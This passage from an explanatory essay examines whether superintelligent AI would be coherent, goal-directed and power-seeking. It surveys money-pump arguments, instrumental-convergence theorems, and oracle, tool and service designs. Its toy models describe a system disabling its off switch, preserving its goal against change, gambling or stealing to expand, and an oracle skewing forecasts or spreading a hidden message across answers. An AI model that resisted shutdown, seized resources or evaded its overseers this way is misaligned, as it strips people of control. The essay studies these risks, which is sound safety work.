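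Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its own preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last of them. Suppose that the agent gives up A in order to choose later between B and C, and that B is worse than A. The rule then requires it to take C, which goes against its preferences only if C is worse than B. But in that case, by transitivity, C is also worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that both later options were worse than A, and would have kept A.

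John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had proposed a different rule, under which the agent accepts a trade only if it strictly prefers what it would get. This also stops the agent from losing its dollar, but Thornley points out that the agent may miss a gain. If it could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, it will refuse the first swap and never reach the second.

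Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences do force it to lose at each step. It relies on the principle that only what lies ahead should affect a choice. Thornley's rule breaks this principle, since two agents with the same options may choose differently if one has turned down something better. Gustafsson aims to show what rationality requires, and the principle may be right for that purpose. But the coherence argument depends on the prediction that advanced AI systems will in fact ignore options they have turned down. It is hard to see why they would, since remembering those options protects them from loss.

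The rule only works, though, if the system remembers the offers it has refused. A language model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of offers it refused in earlier ones, so someone could exploit it by spreading the trades over several conversations.

In the discussion below Thornley's essay, one critic complains that he defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly and asks for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. The same critic points out that a system could break the conditions in one tiny matter that never comes up. No utility function would then describe the system exactly, but this would hardly reassure anyone. The second point seems right to me in practice, and it shows how little the exact theorem matters to the debate about risk. A nearly coherent system could be nearly as dangerous as a fully coherent one, and the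 theorem does not establish how close to coherent a superintelligence would be.

There is also reason to expect gaps to shrink. A gap in the drug designer's preferences can be modelled as a disagreement between two standards, speed of cure and safety. Suppose the designer changes its plans only when the change makes neither speed nor safety worse. Half the proposals it considers would gain 10 points of speed and lose 1 point of safety, and the other half would do the reverse, so it rejects them all and gains nothing. If it accepted every proposal whose gain exceeded its loss, each standard would rise by an average of 4.5 points per proposal. A designer that followed this policy would do better by both standards and behave as if it were maximising their sum. The pressure to adopt such a policy is weak where proposals are rare or the stakes are small, and it doesn't determine the rate at which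 the designer should trade speed for safety.

Whether gaps in a system's preferences persist matters in practice, because Thornley has since proposed incomplete preferences as a safety measure. A system with no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later would have less reason to try to prevent shutdown. The philosopher Adam Bales, who asks whether AI will avoid exploitation, also concludes that the simple coherence argument fails, although he takes a somewhat different view of money pumps.

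### Leaning towards an outcome

Even if no theorem guarantees coherence, competence might still push systems towards it. In *Coherence Arguments Imply a Force for Goal-Directed Behavior* (2021), Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, argues that coherence arguments still give us some reason to expect goal-directedness, despite Shah's objection. In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), she asks how strong this force is and where it would stop, and gives some of the best reasons to doubt how far it would go.

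Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximiser. Such a machine makes an outcome more likely in a range of circumstances, but doesn't take every opportunity to bring it about. Full maximisation would take an impossible amount of computation, so every real goal-directed system, including every human, is a pseudo-agent. The important difference between these systems is how close they come to maximisation.

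She illustrates the range with a thermostat. An ordinary one switches the heating on and off, and a better one might also open and close the windows. A far more extreme system keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and development, influencing your culture and building a mining empire. All of these systems tend to produce the same outcome, but only the last is frightening, and it differs from the others in how widely it searches for ways to keep the room warm.

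Grace thinks there may be many useful systems that are even less like maximisers than people are, which she calls weak pseudo-agents. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough well-chosen reflexes, it could reliably tidy a house. It would not look for strange new ways to tidy it, and it would have no tendency to become more coherent unless one of its reflexes happened to lead there. However, someone has to choose the reflexes, and a robot that tidied only familiar houses would fall short of superintelligence. A system that could cope with any house, laboratory or company would need some way to work out what to do in situations that nobody had foreseen. It couldn't be only a list of reflexes, but it could still do this without applying the same goal to everything.

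Commercial incentives both favour and discourage goal-directed systems. A goal-directed system saves its owner the work of deciding which steps to take, and a better maximiser saves more of it. But if maximisers do terrible things whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they will also do many smaller things that their owners dislike, and buyers will notice. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to favour a moderate degree of agency, though probably more than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. This reasoning assumes that the harm appears early and in small amounts. If a system's goal diverged from its owner's only in rare, high-stakes situations, buyers would see no early harm that could put them off.

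A system might also make itself more coherent, since it has a reason to correct any inconsistencies that it notices are losing it money. Grace gives an example in which such a correction fails. A system prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences still form a circle. Grace suspects that such failures are rarer than successful corrections, and a superintelligence could presumably check all its preferences at once. Even then, it could remove the circle by changing its mind about any one of the fruits, and the coherence conditions give it no reason to choose one repair over another.

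*Contra "Strong Coherence"* points out that humans and other mammals value play, friendship and love for their own sake, although these presumably evolved because they helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. Evolution selected for a single quantity and produced creatures with many separate values, which counts against the idea that strong selection yields a system whose only goal is the thing selected for. It is weaker evidence against coherence, since a person can love both friends and music and still trade them off consistently. But people often don't seem to do so, and they seem to become much more competent without first settling such conflicts. For example, someone who studies chemistry for a year will be better at designing drugs but may be no closer to deciding how much money a friendship is worth.

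Some consistency seems necessary for difficult work. A drug designer that switched to a different bacterium every morning would use up its reagents without finding a cure, and Nate Soares has argued that a system that succeeds at long, hard tasks will also have a persistent drive towards outcomes. Researchers have also begun to measure how consistent language models' preferences are. But consistency within a task falls far short of the single consistent goal that the coherence argument is meant to establish. The designer may weigh speed against safety the same way throughout a six-month project, then weigh them differently in the next, when it is assigned a new goal. Each project has its own utility function, and within a project the designer has no inconsistent preferences that someone could exploit to take its money.

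Losses can still occur when systems with different tasks work against each other. Suppose a company assigns one AI system to cut its electricity bill and another to protect its tissue samples. Every evening the first raises the freezer's temperature, every morning the second lowers it again, and the company pays for both adjustments. Each system is perfectly coherent, but the company is being money-pumped, because it keeps paying to return to the same temperature. It could solve the problem by putting a single system with a single goal in charge of everything, or by fixing the freezer's temperature at minus 80 degrees and leaving both systems as they are.

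## When does having a goal lead to long-range planning and acquiring resources?

A superintelligence that consistently pursued one goal might still finish its task and stop. Omohundro and Bostrom worry about an agent that also plans far ahead and accumulates money, machines and computing power. They argue that this behaviour follows from having a goal, whatever the goal is. If they are right, anyone who accepts that a superintelligence would have a goal must also accept that it would plan far ahead and accumulate resources.

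### From ends to means

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro starts with the changes a system could make to itself. The system only has to find a faster algorithm once to benefit from it in everything it does afterwards, so it has a strong reason to look for one. A change that accidentally altered its goal would do harm for just as long, so it also has reason to study its own design, write its goal down as an explicit utility function and protect that function from tampering. The chess robot in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* resists a change that would make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It also seeks money for chess books and tutors, preferably soon, because it can use early money for longer and can stop others from getting it first.

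Omohundro allows for a few exceptions. For example, a system might add retaliation to its goals if showing this to its rivals would deter them from attacking.

Bostrom states a premise that is easy to miss in the chess example: the goal "extends some way into the future". An agent with such a goal can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists later and still has the same goal. Better reasoning and technology also improve its chances, and resources give it more to work with. Bostrom qualifies most of these claims. For example, an agent that can get reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own, and a sea squirt larva digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a rock.

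Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to keep acquiring resources past a modest level, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including backup systems and defences. Expansion would also take very little effort, since a single self-copying probe would be enough to start colonising space. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to calculate better plans for the planet and to guard it. But he says acquisition may not be worthwhile if the agent lacks the technology to do it easily, or if competitors of similar power already hold what it could take.

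### Producing or investing

All of these means cost something now and bring a benefit later, so they are investments. A small model shows when they pay.

Imagine a system that makes an antibiotic and starts with a capacity of one batch a month. Each month it either produces as many batches as its capacity allows or spends the whole month doubling its capacity. Its goal is to make as many batches as possible within T months. It should do all its doubling first, because capacity added early counts in every later month. If it doubles k times and then produces for the remaining months, its total is

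2^k × (T − k)

With ten months, never investing gives 10 batches, while doubling capacity each month for eight months and then producing for two gives 256 × 2 = 512. A ninth doubling would give the same total, because it would halve the production time. Someone who inspected this system in month seven would find a large factory and no antibiotic. With only one month, the system should produce, since doubling would leave no time to make anything. With two months, investing and producing immediately give the same output, and with three or more, investing gives more.

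The same arithmetic shows why it matters whether a goal is assigned or standing. Ten separate one-month assignments produce 10 batches, because no single assignment gives the system a reason to expand. A standing goal that covers the same ten months produces 512. The system's owner presumably cares about all ten months and might then assign the expansion as a separate task, in which case the factory would still grow, but the owner would decide how far.

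A system can have a long-lasting goal without planning far ahead. Suppose the ten-month system only ever plans the next three months. Whenever at least three months remain, its best plan begins with a doubling, because this yields 4 batches for each unit of current capacity instead of 3. The system therefore doubles eight times and makes 512 batches, just as it would if it planned all ten months. If it looked only one month ahead, it would never invest. So the planning horizon matters mainly relative to how long an investment takes to produce a net gain. A factory may take years, but extra computing time might take minutes. Anyone who hopes to make a system safe by shortening its horizon therefore has to consider the fastest investment available to it.

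Suppose the future is endless but the system discounts it, so that each month's delay multiplies the value of a batch by a fixed factor γ between 0 and 1. Never investing is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Doubling once and then producing is worth 2γ/(1 − γ), so it is the better plan only if γ is greater than 1/2. With γ = 0.9, the two plans are worth 10 and 18, and with γ = 0.4, they are worth about 1.7 and 1.3.

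In the endless version, if one doubling is worthwhile, so is every later one, so a system that always took the better option would expand forever and never make any antibiotic. This result comes from the unrealistic assumption that capacity can keep doubling. If a month of investment instead multiplies capacity by a smaller factor g, investing is worthwhile only while gγ is greater than 1. With γ = 0.9, the system would stop investing once a month's investment increased capacity by less than about 11%.

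Bostrom considers a similar case, in which an agent discounts the future at a constant rate and the speed of light slows its expansion, and he concludes that it would keep expanding. In the antibiotic model, each doubling uses a whole month's output, so the amount required rises as the factory grows. The resources needed for one more space probe do not rise in this way. With γ = 0.9, a machine that adds one batch a month forever, starting next month, is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 batches. The system should acquire such a machine whenever doing so takes fewer than 9 batches, however many it already has.

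### Risk, and the chance of being switched off

Trying to acquire resources can also backfire. Suppose each attempt by the system to double its capacity has a probability p of ending everything, perhaps because the owners notice and dismantle it. In the endless version, one doubling is worthwhile only if 2γ(1 − p) is greater than 1. With γ = 0.9, the system will accept a risk of up to about 44%. However patient it is, it won't accept a risk of more than 50% for a doubling. If success would instead multiply its capacity by a thousand, it would accept a risk of almost 99.9%.

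With a ten-month deadline, no discounting and a 40% risk at each attempt, the results are as follows.

| Doublings | Batches if every attempt succeeds | Chance that every attempt succeeds | Expected batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 18 | 60% | 10.8 |
| 2 | 32 | 36% | 11.5 |
| 4 | 96 | 13% | 12.4 |
| 6 | 256 | 5% | 11.9 |
| 8 | 512 | 2% | 8.6 |

Four doublings tie with five for the highest expected total, so a system that maximises expected batches would accept an 87% chance of making nothing to raise its average by about a quarter. Few factory owners would take that gamble. The system takes it because, under its goal, the hundredth batch is worth as much as the first. A system whose goal gave most weight to the first few batches would turn it down.

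The chance of being switched off has the same effect as discounting. Suppose γ = 0.9 and there is a 10% chance each month that the system is switched off for good. Each month's delay then reduces the value of a batch by a factor of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so never investing is worth about 5.3 instead of 10. If the system could disable the switch without losing any output, it would nearly double that value. If the chance of being switched off were above about 44% a month, doubling would not be worth the delay and the system would have no reason to invest. Frequent replacement therefore weakens the incentive to build up resources, but the system still has a reason to prevent the replacement if it can.

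Similar reasoning applies when someone might change the system's goal, as long as the system judges its future output by its current goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires a system to preserve its goals. On their view, a system that switched its goal from making antibiotics to making vaccines could then rationally make vaccines. A commenter on the paper replied that people will probably build systems that judge later states by their present values, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that don't. If so, a system would preserve its goal because of the kind of preferences it has, and having a goal would not guarantee this.

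### Goals that can be satisfied

Suppose the system's goal is to make three batches within ten months. It can do this in three months without expanding, and expanding would not be quicker. One doubling followed by two months of production also takes three months, as do two doublings followed by one month of production. If expansion is free and safe, the system has no preference either way, but even a slight cost or risk would be a reason not to expand.

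Bostrom points out that a limited goal could still lead to unlimited acquisition. A system that has to make 32 paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may acquire more resources to count and test them again. The benefit soon becomes tiny, though. Suppose the antibiotic system starts with a 1% doubt about its three batches, and each month of testing at its original capacity cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth. The seven months it has to spare are enough to reduce the doubt to one in a billion. A larger laboratory could improve its chances by at most one in a billion, so the system should not build it if doing so carried even a one-in-a-million risk of losing the batches. Bostrom accepts that the testing goes on only while no other action has a higher expected utility.

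In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nate Sharadin asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. If any increase in the probability of success counts, then building the larger laboratory promotes the goal of making three batches. But this is a very weak sense of promotion, and we can't infer much from it about whether the system would build the laboratory if it had a better option.

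A goal can also be finite but far beyond a system's current means. To make 300 batches in ten months, the antibiotic system has to double its capacity at least seven times. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a system that turned the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. One proof would satisfy this goal, but nobody knows how much computing it would take to find one. The incentive to acquire resources therefore depends on the gap between what the goal requires and what the system already has, and this gap may be smaller for a highly capable system.

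### Counting the goals that favour power

The model only covers goals about antibiotics. To say that agents with *most* goals would seek power, one needs a way to count goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, supplied one and used it to prove the best-known theorems on the subject. (Rohin Shah, who criticised the coherence argument, is one of the co-authors.)

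In this model, the world is a finite set of states. At each step the agent's action takes it to another state, and a reward function assigns each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, which maximizes its total discounted reward. Power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, measured by how well an optimal agent starting from a given state would do on average across many reward functions.

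A simplified version of their main example shows how the counting works. An agent can shut down for good or enter a room with two states, A and B, and stay in whichever it likes. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three possible final states, and a patient agent will go to the state with a reward of 3. In two of the six cases that means shutting down, and in the other four it means entering the room. If the room had 99 states and every final state had a different reward, shutting down would be best in only one case in a hundred.

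To determine what "most reward functions" favour in the theorems, we take any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many versions favour each option. Every version counts equally, however unlikely a developer would be to choose it or training to produce it.

The theorems also require a symmetry in the environment. The futures available after one action must include a relabelled copy of the futures available after the other. In the paper's example, the agent can enter a room on the left or a room on the right, and each room has two states that it can move between. It can stay in either state of the right-hand room, but in only one state of the left-hand room. Everything it could do on the left therefore has a counterpart on the right, but not the reverse. As long as the agent cannot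 get from one room to the other, at least as many shuffled reward functions favour going right as going left. Where neither set of futures contains a copy of the other, this theorem does not determine which action is favoured. The condition is often met when a patient agent can either shut down permanently or stay alive, because shutdown offers only one long-run future and staying alive usually offers at least one equally simple future.

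The planning horizon also matters. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution and the agent cares only about the next state, it is equally likely to go left or right, because having more options later doesn't affect its choice.

The theorems are less informative about how strongly an agent would prefer power. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent homes has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With n homes to choose from, the power is n/(n + 1), so a tenth home raises it only from 0.900 to about 0.909. An agent that already has many good options gains little on average from another, unlike the antibiotic system, which would always benefit from a larger factory.

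### From optimal agents to trained ones

No real system follows an optimal policy in a complicated world, and Turner and colleagues left the extension to learned policies for later work. A theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the result to policies that are slightly worse than optimal. The two-home example shows why this is plausible. If an agent's mistakes lose it at most 0.1, it can still expect at least 0.567 from a choice of two homes, which is more than the 0.5 it can expect from shutdown.

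In a 2022 follow-up paper, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of near-optimality and studied "retargetable" decision-makers, which can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their parameters. Suppose that for every parameter setting that leads a system to shut down, there are two similar settings, one that leads it to A and one that leads it to B. Most settings will then keep it running, even if its decisions are far from optimal.

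But training does not pick parameters at random. A lab that rewards a system for allowing itself to be shut down is searching for settings that are rare by this count. If no training task gave the system a chance to avoid shutdown, the reward cannot have directly strengthened or weakened that behaviour, so what the system does when it gets the chance will depend on how it generalises from other tasks. The theorems show which behaviour most settings lead to, but knowing which settings a lab is likely to end up with requires separate evidence about training.

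### Does a useful means become a catastrophic one?

The philosopher David Thorstad centres his criticism on this gap. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that writers often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve its goals. A stronger claim is that the agent will pursue power, and the strongest is that it will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss the same point using the example of states, which may seek power without destroying all their competitors if they place even a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

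A defender of the convergence thesis can reply that a large enough gain may outweigh a modest value. Suppose the antibiotic system can expand only by stealing equipment, and it treats the first theft as being as bad as losing 1,000 batches but adds no penalty for later thefts. It won't steal if it has ten months, because expanding would gain it only 502 batches, but with eleven months the gain rises to 1,013 and the same penalty no longer deters it. It would refrain at any horizon if no number of batches could outweigh theft, or if the penalty grew as fast as the gains. Thorstad recognises this kind of failure, which he calls "rapid swamping", but notes that a misaligned system need not be dangerous, for example if it only values green tea slightly too highly. He says that defenders of the thesis need to give more reason to expect rapid swamping in the systems people will actually deploy.

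He also thinks that modern language models understand instructions too well to make the errors in the standard examples. When he told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused on moral grounds. The refusal is some evidence that the model understands what people mean by such an instruction, but weaker evidence about what a system would do over a long task with real tools. Developers have begun to observe how systems behave during such tasks.

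Thorstad has three objections to the theorems themselves. The first is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Power as they define it is also compatible with any goal, including saving the whales. Thorstad reads the theorems correctly, so defenders would need other support for the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity, such as the fact that people and machines sometimes compete for electricity.

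For the second objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland has 99 states and the room has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 99 cases out of 101. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would then enter Dreamland and stay there, and engineers could remove the danger by adding enough harmless states. If we reply that an intelligent agent would see that all these states are much the same, we concede that counting states was never a good way to predict what the agent would do.

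This seems to me a serious objection to the counting method, because the result depends on how finely we divide up the world. The objection is much weaker against the investment argument. A system whose goal is to make antibiotics has no use for Dreamland, however many states it contains, since nobody makes antibiotics there. But this reply assumes that the goal is about producing things in the outside world, and the theorems were supposed to hold without such an assumption.

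The third objection is that facts about shuffled goals tell us little about an agent with a particular goal. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If the values he puts on these two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her, and if blackmail and murder were also options, most ways of shuffling the values would make him prefer a crime. This doesn't mean he nearly became a criminal, because he did not acquire his values at random, just as an AI system does not acquire its goals at random in training.

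Defenders can accept this and still treat power-seeking as the default that training has to overcome. How worried we should be then depends on how reliably training overcomes it, and whether anyone can check the result before deployment. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, presents the argument for catastrophic risk this way, though he is unsure how hard alignment will be. He adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

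### Agents with random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow models an agent whose goals are unknown by supposing that its desires are chosen at random, and finds that instrumental rationality still makes some choices more likely than others. The agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve its desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering humanity might close some options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

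These tendencies can conflict. An early move that opens up more choices later is part of more possible plans, which makes the agent more likely to choose it. But such plans also leave more to chance, which makes the agent less likely to choose them. Gallow says he has no idea which effect would be stronger in a given case. The antibiotic model has a similar conflict, because expansion creates more capacity but may end in disaster. Which consideration prevails in that model depends on p and γ.

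One reply to Gallow is that a decision model can show whether agents would gather resources only if it includes an action that gathers them. If the model lists only unrelated options, a random agent will show no special interest in resources. Cappelen and colleagues note another limitation. Gallow's result holds at least when we know nothing about the AI system's goals, but we may know something about them. For instance, we may know that a company trained the system to complete long projects, which would make goals that benefit from resources more likely than a random draw suggests. That training might equally make a dislike of theft more likely.

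Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the convergence thesis. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utility function is drawn at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences, and makes it almost certain that the agent cares about something. If one position offers every prospect that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If that position also gives the agent a higher probability of getting whatever it wants, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to reach it.

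Gallow objects that defining power as an ability to achieve one's ends without drawbacks makes it useful by definition, and so makes the thesis uninteresting. Tarsney agrees that his first results are elementary, but thinks an agent's willingness to accept a risk for the sake of power is informative. He also shows that, under some idealised assumptions, survival and free information count as forms of power in his sense. The greater difficulty is that real choices usually close some options while opening others, so one position is rarely better than another in every respect.

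In those cases there may be no fact about which position gives more power. Consider a version of Tarsney's example with four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and the fourth worth 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second, so it chooses the first. An agent that is hard to please, with only one outcome worth 1 and the others worth 0, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second, so it chooses the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of random agents, unless we know more about how their goals came about.

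The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser could do better, whether it is easy or hard to please, and being close to absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the convergence thesis to predict most about a system with a good chance of gaining almost complete control, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require giving up a great deal. The thesis predicts much less in a world like the present one, where many powerful parties limit one another and seeking power is risky, so an agent might prefer something closer to a quiet private life.

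An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself, as many people do. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so agents may still tend to seek power overall. Developers could try to make aversion more likely through training.

One agent can also gain power without others losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. The antibiotic system could likewise double its capacity harmlessly by buying machines that nobody else wanted, but not if the new machines needed the electricity that keeps a hospital running.

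## Could a system be superintelligent without pursuing goals of its own?

The arguments about power-seeking all start from a system that already has a goal. Several researchers have proposed designs for very capable systems that would have no goals, or only small and brief ones. If any of these designs could be superhuman at nearly every cognitive task, the logical version of the bundling claim would be false.

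The designs are easier to compare on a single task. Suppose a health ministry has two million doses of a new vaccine and six months to protect as many people as it can. Someone has to decide which districts come first, keep the doses cold in transit, and respond when a truck breaks down or people stay home because of a rumour.

### Who does what in a vaccine campaign

An agent that ran the campaign would need a goal, knowledge of the situation, the ability to plan, and the means to carry out a plan. A person usually has all four, but people also divide them among themselves. A patient supplies the goal of getting well, while a doctor supplies the knowledge and the plan. The executor of a will supplies everything except the goal, which came from someone who has died. The ministry could divide its campaign in similar ways.

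| | With an oracle | With AI services | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the goal? | The ministry | The ministry, which assigns each service a small part of it | The agent, for six months, after the ministry assigns it |
| Who draws up plans? | The oracle, when officials ask for one | Several planning services, in competition | The agent |
| Who chooses a plan? | Officials | Officials, with advice from other services | The agent |
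| Who carries it out? | Ministry staff | Staff, and services with fixed budgets and deadlines | The agent, through the staff and software it directs |
| What happens when a truck breaks down? | Staff notice and ask a new question | A routing service finds another truck within its budget, or an official decides | The agent changes the plan |

Dividing the work like this shows that the components of agency are separable in principle, but there is less evidence that they can be separated in practice. A security consultant can plan a burglary without wanting to commit one, and Google Maps plans people's journeys without having any preference about where they go. But the consultant has goals of his own, which he sets aside for the job, and Google Maps plans only journeys. It remains an open question whether developers could train a general, superhuman planner without also giving it preferences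 about outcomes, which might distort its plans.

### Oracles, and forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle answers questions and takes no other action. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Confinement makes it harder for an oracle to acquire resources, but the oracle could still plan far ahead and learn quickly. It could even have goals, since it might choose its answers for their effects. A ministry using an oracle would also work more slowly, because its staff would have to think of the right question, read the answer and do the work themselves.

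An answer can have the wrong kind of effect when it changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose the ministry asks how many people a clinic will vaccinate next week, then sends the clinic exactly that many doses. If 8,000 people want the vaccine, a forecast of 8,000 will be right, but so will a forecast of 3,000, because the clinic will run out after 3,000 injections. An oracle that is unsure of the demand can guarantee a perfect score by forecasting zero, because the clinic will then have no doses to give.

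Even an oracle whose only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors can do so by making the world more predictable, or by steering its users towards questions with predictable answers. Genewein and colleagues regard an oracle in a persistent world as an agent that acts through text, and they think this kind of incentive means the basic safety problems remain.

Whether a real oracle would learn to do this depends on how developers train it. If they use only records of past campaigns, the oracle's answers cannot affect the numbers that determine its score, so training doesn't reward influence. If they keep retraining it on campaigns that used its forecasts, low forecasts will score better, and training will favour them even if nothing inside the system represents why.

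Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs to deal with manipulation. The first is a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. Suppose that in a random 1% of weeks, software hides the forecast from everyone and the ministry sends its usual 10,000 doses. The oracle then earns a score for how close its forecast came. In the other 99% of weeks, officials read the forecast and the oracle scores zero whatever happens. The expected score for a forecast *a* is therefore

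0.01 × (expected accuracy of *a* if nobody reads it)

The oracle now does best by forecasting 8,000, and badly by forecasting zero, because a clinic with 10,000 doses will vaccinate all 8,000 people who want the vaccine. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle can influence the world only when it has nothing to gain from doing so. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the hidden weeks occur only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so real officials always get their forecast.

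The drawback is that the oracle describes a world in which nobody hears its answer. This is useful for forecasting an outbreak that officials hope to prevent, since acting on a good forecast can make it false. It is much less useful for predicting what will happen if officials follow the oracle's advice.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits how much information the oracle can transmit. If officials draw up eight plans and the oracle returns only the number of the best one, each answer carries three bits, too little to convey a persuasive argument. But the oracle cannot suggest a plan that the officials haven't listed. And if it remembers earlier questions, it could spread a message across many answers. A thousand answers carry 3,000 bits, enough to encode a short paragraph, so its operators would need to prevent it from coordinating them.

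### Tools, and plans that are dangerous whoever carries them out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in the early 2010s that we should expect advanced AI to work like Google Maps. The writer Gwern Branwen quotes and disputes his reasoning in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. On Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and the alternatives. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from what the program does with the result in nearly all modern software, and that a program that only calculates and displays doesn't want anything.

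A tool of this kind would be less agent-like than an oracle that has a goal and lacks only the means to act on it. The tool could still learn, and it could calculate a plan for the next fifty years, but it would not pursue the plan or gather resources for it.

But a dangerous plan is dangerous whoever carries it out. Suppose officials ask a tool for the plan that will produce the most recorded vaccinations. The top-scoring plan might be to pay clinics for each injection they record, which would lead some of them to record injections they never gave. Or it might be to frighten people with false reports of an outbreak. A tool can find such plans without having goals of its own, because a thorough search will turn up plans that score well at the expense of whatever the criterion leaves out.

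Even officials who review every plan will make mistakes. If one plan in a hundred is dangerous and reviewers catch 99% of the dangerous ones, a ministry that reviews 50 plans a day will miss one about every 200 days. Gwern expects people to check less as they come to trust a tool. He also cites Armstrong's worry that the tool's summary may leave out a plan's main drawback or make the plan look as attractive as possible.

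Karnofsky replies that a tool might misinterpret a question but has no reason to trick anyone. Drexler helps explain when this is true by distinguishing advice that would work from advice that people would accept. Suppose plan A would prevent 900 deaths if the ministry adopted it, and the chance of adoption is 50%. Plan B would prevent only 700, but a frightening presentation raises its chance of adoption to 90%. A system that maximises the expected number of deaths prevented would present plan B, because 90% of 700 is 630 and 50% of 900 is only 450. A system that ranks plans by what would happen *if* the ministry adopted them would present plan A, and would gain nothing by frightening anyone. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems with perversely appealing messages, since a ministry might prefer to buy advice that it enjoys reading.

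Ranking plans this way removes the incentive to manipulate officials, but it doesn't make the plans safe. If the criterion is recorded vaccinations, paying clinics for each recorded injection may still rank first. To address this, the ministry needs a better criterion, or a second system that looks for flaws in the first system's plans.

The best plan might also be to stop using the system as a tool. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a plan can use the AI itself as a resource. If the system is better than any official at redirecting trucks, an unbiased search may well find that the best plan is to put it in charge of them. That recommendation would not be evidence that the system wants power. The ministry can decline it, but would then have to choose a plan that it expects to work less well.

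### Many services with small tasks

In his 2019 report, Drexler divides the work further, among a large and growing collection of AI services that together provide general capability. Some of these services develop new ones. Agents are one type of product among many, and the collection as a whole does not need an agent to run it.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), Drexler restates the idea for the era of language models and describes how such a system would take on a large project. Several AI planners propose competing plans and criticise one another's. People choose among the plans, with advice from other systems about problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems carry out tasks with defined authority and resources, and the results inform the next round of planning. For the vaccine campaign, one service might get 40 trucks, a fuel budget and a week to supply the northern districts.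 It could be superhumanly good at this task and still have nothing left to do when the week ended.

Drexler's design assigns each service a short-term goal and a budget, whereas the standard picture is of a system that has a standing goal, plans far ahead and acquires resources without a set limit. He argues that such tasks don't produce the usual instrumental goals, because doing a job on time and within budget means using fewer resources. He also separates learning from use, so the routing service can stay unchanged between updates.

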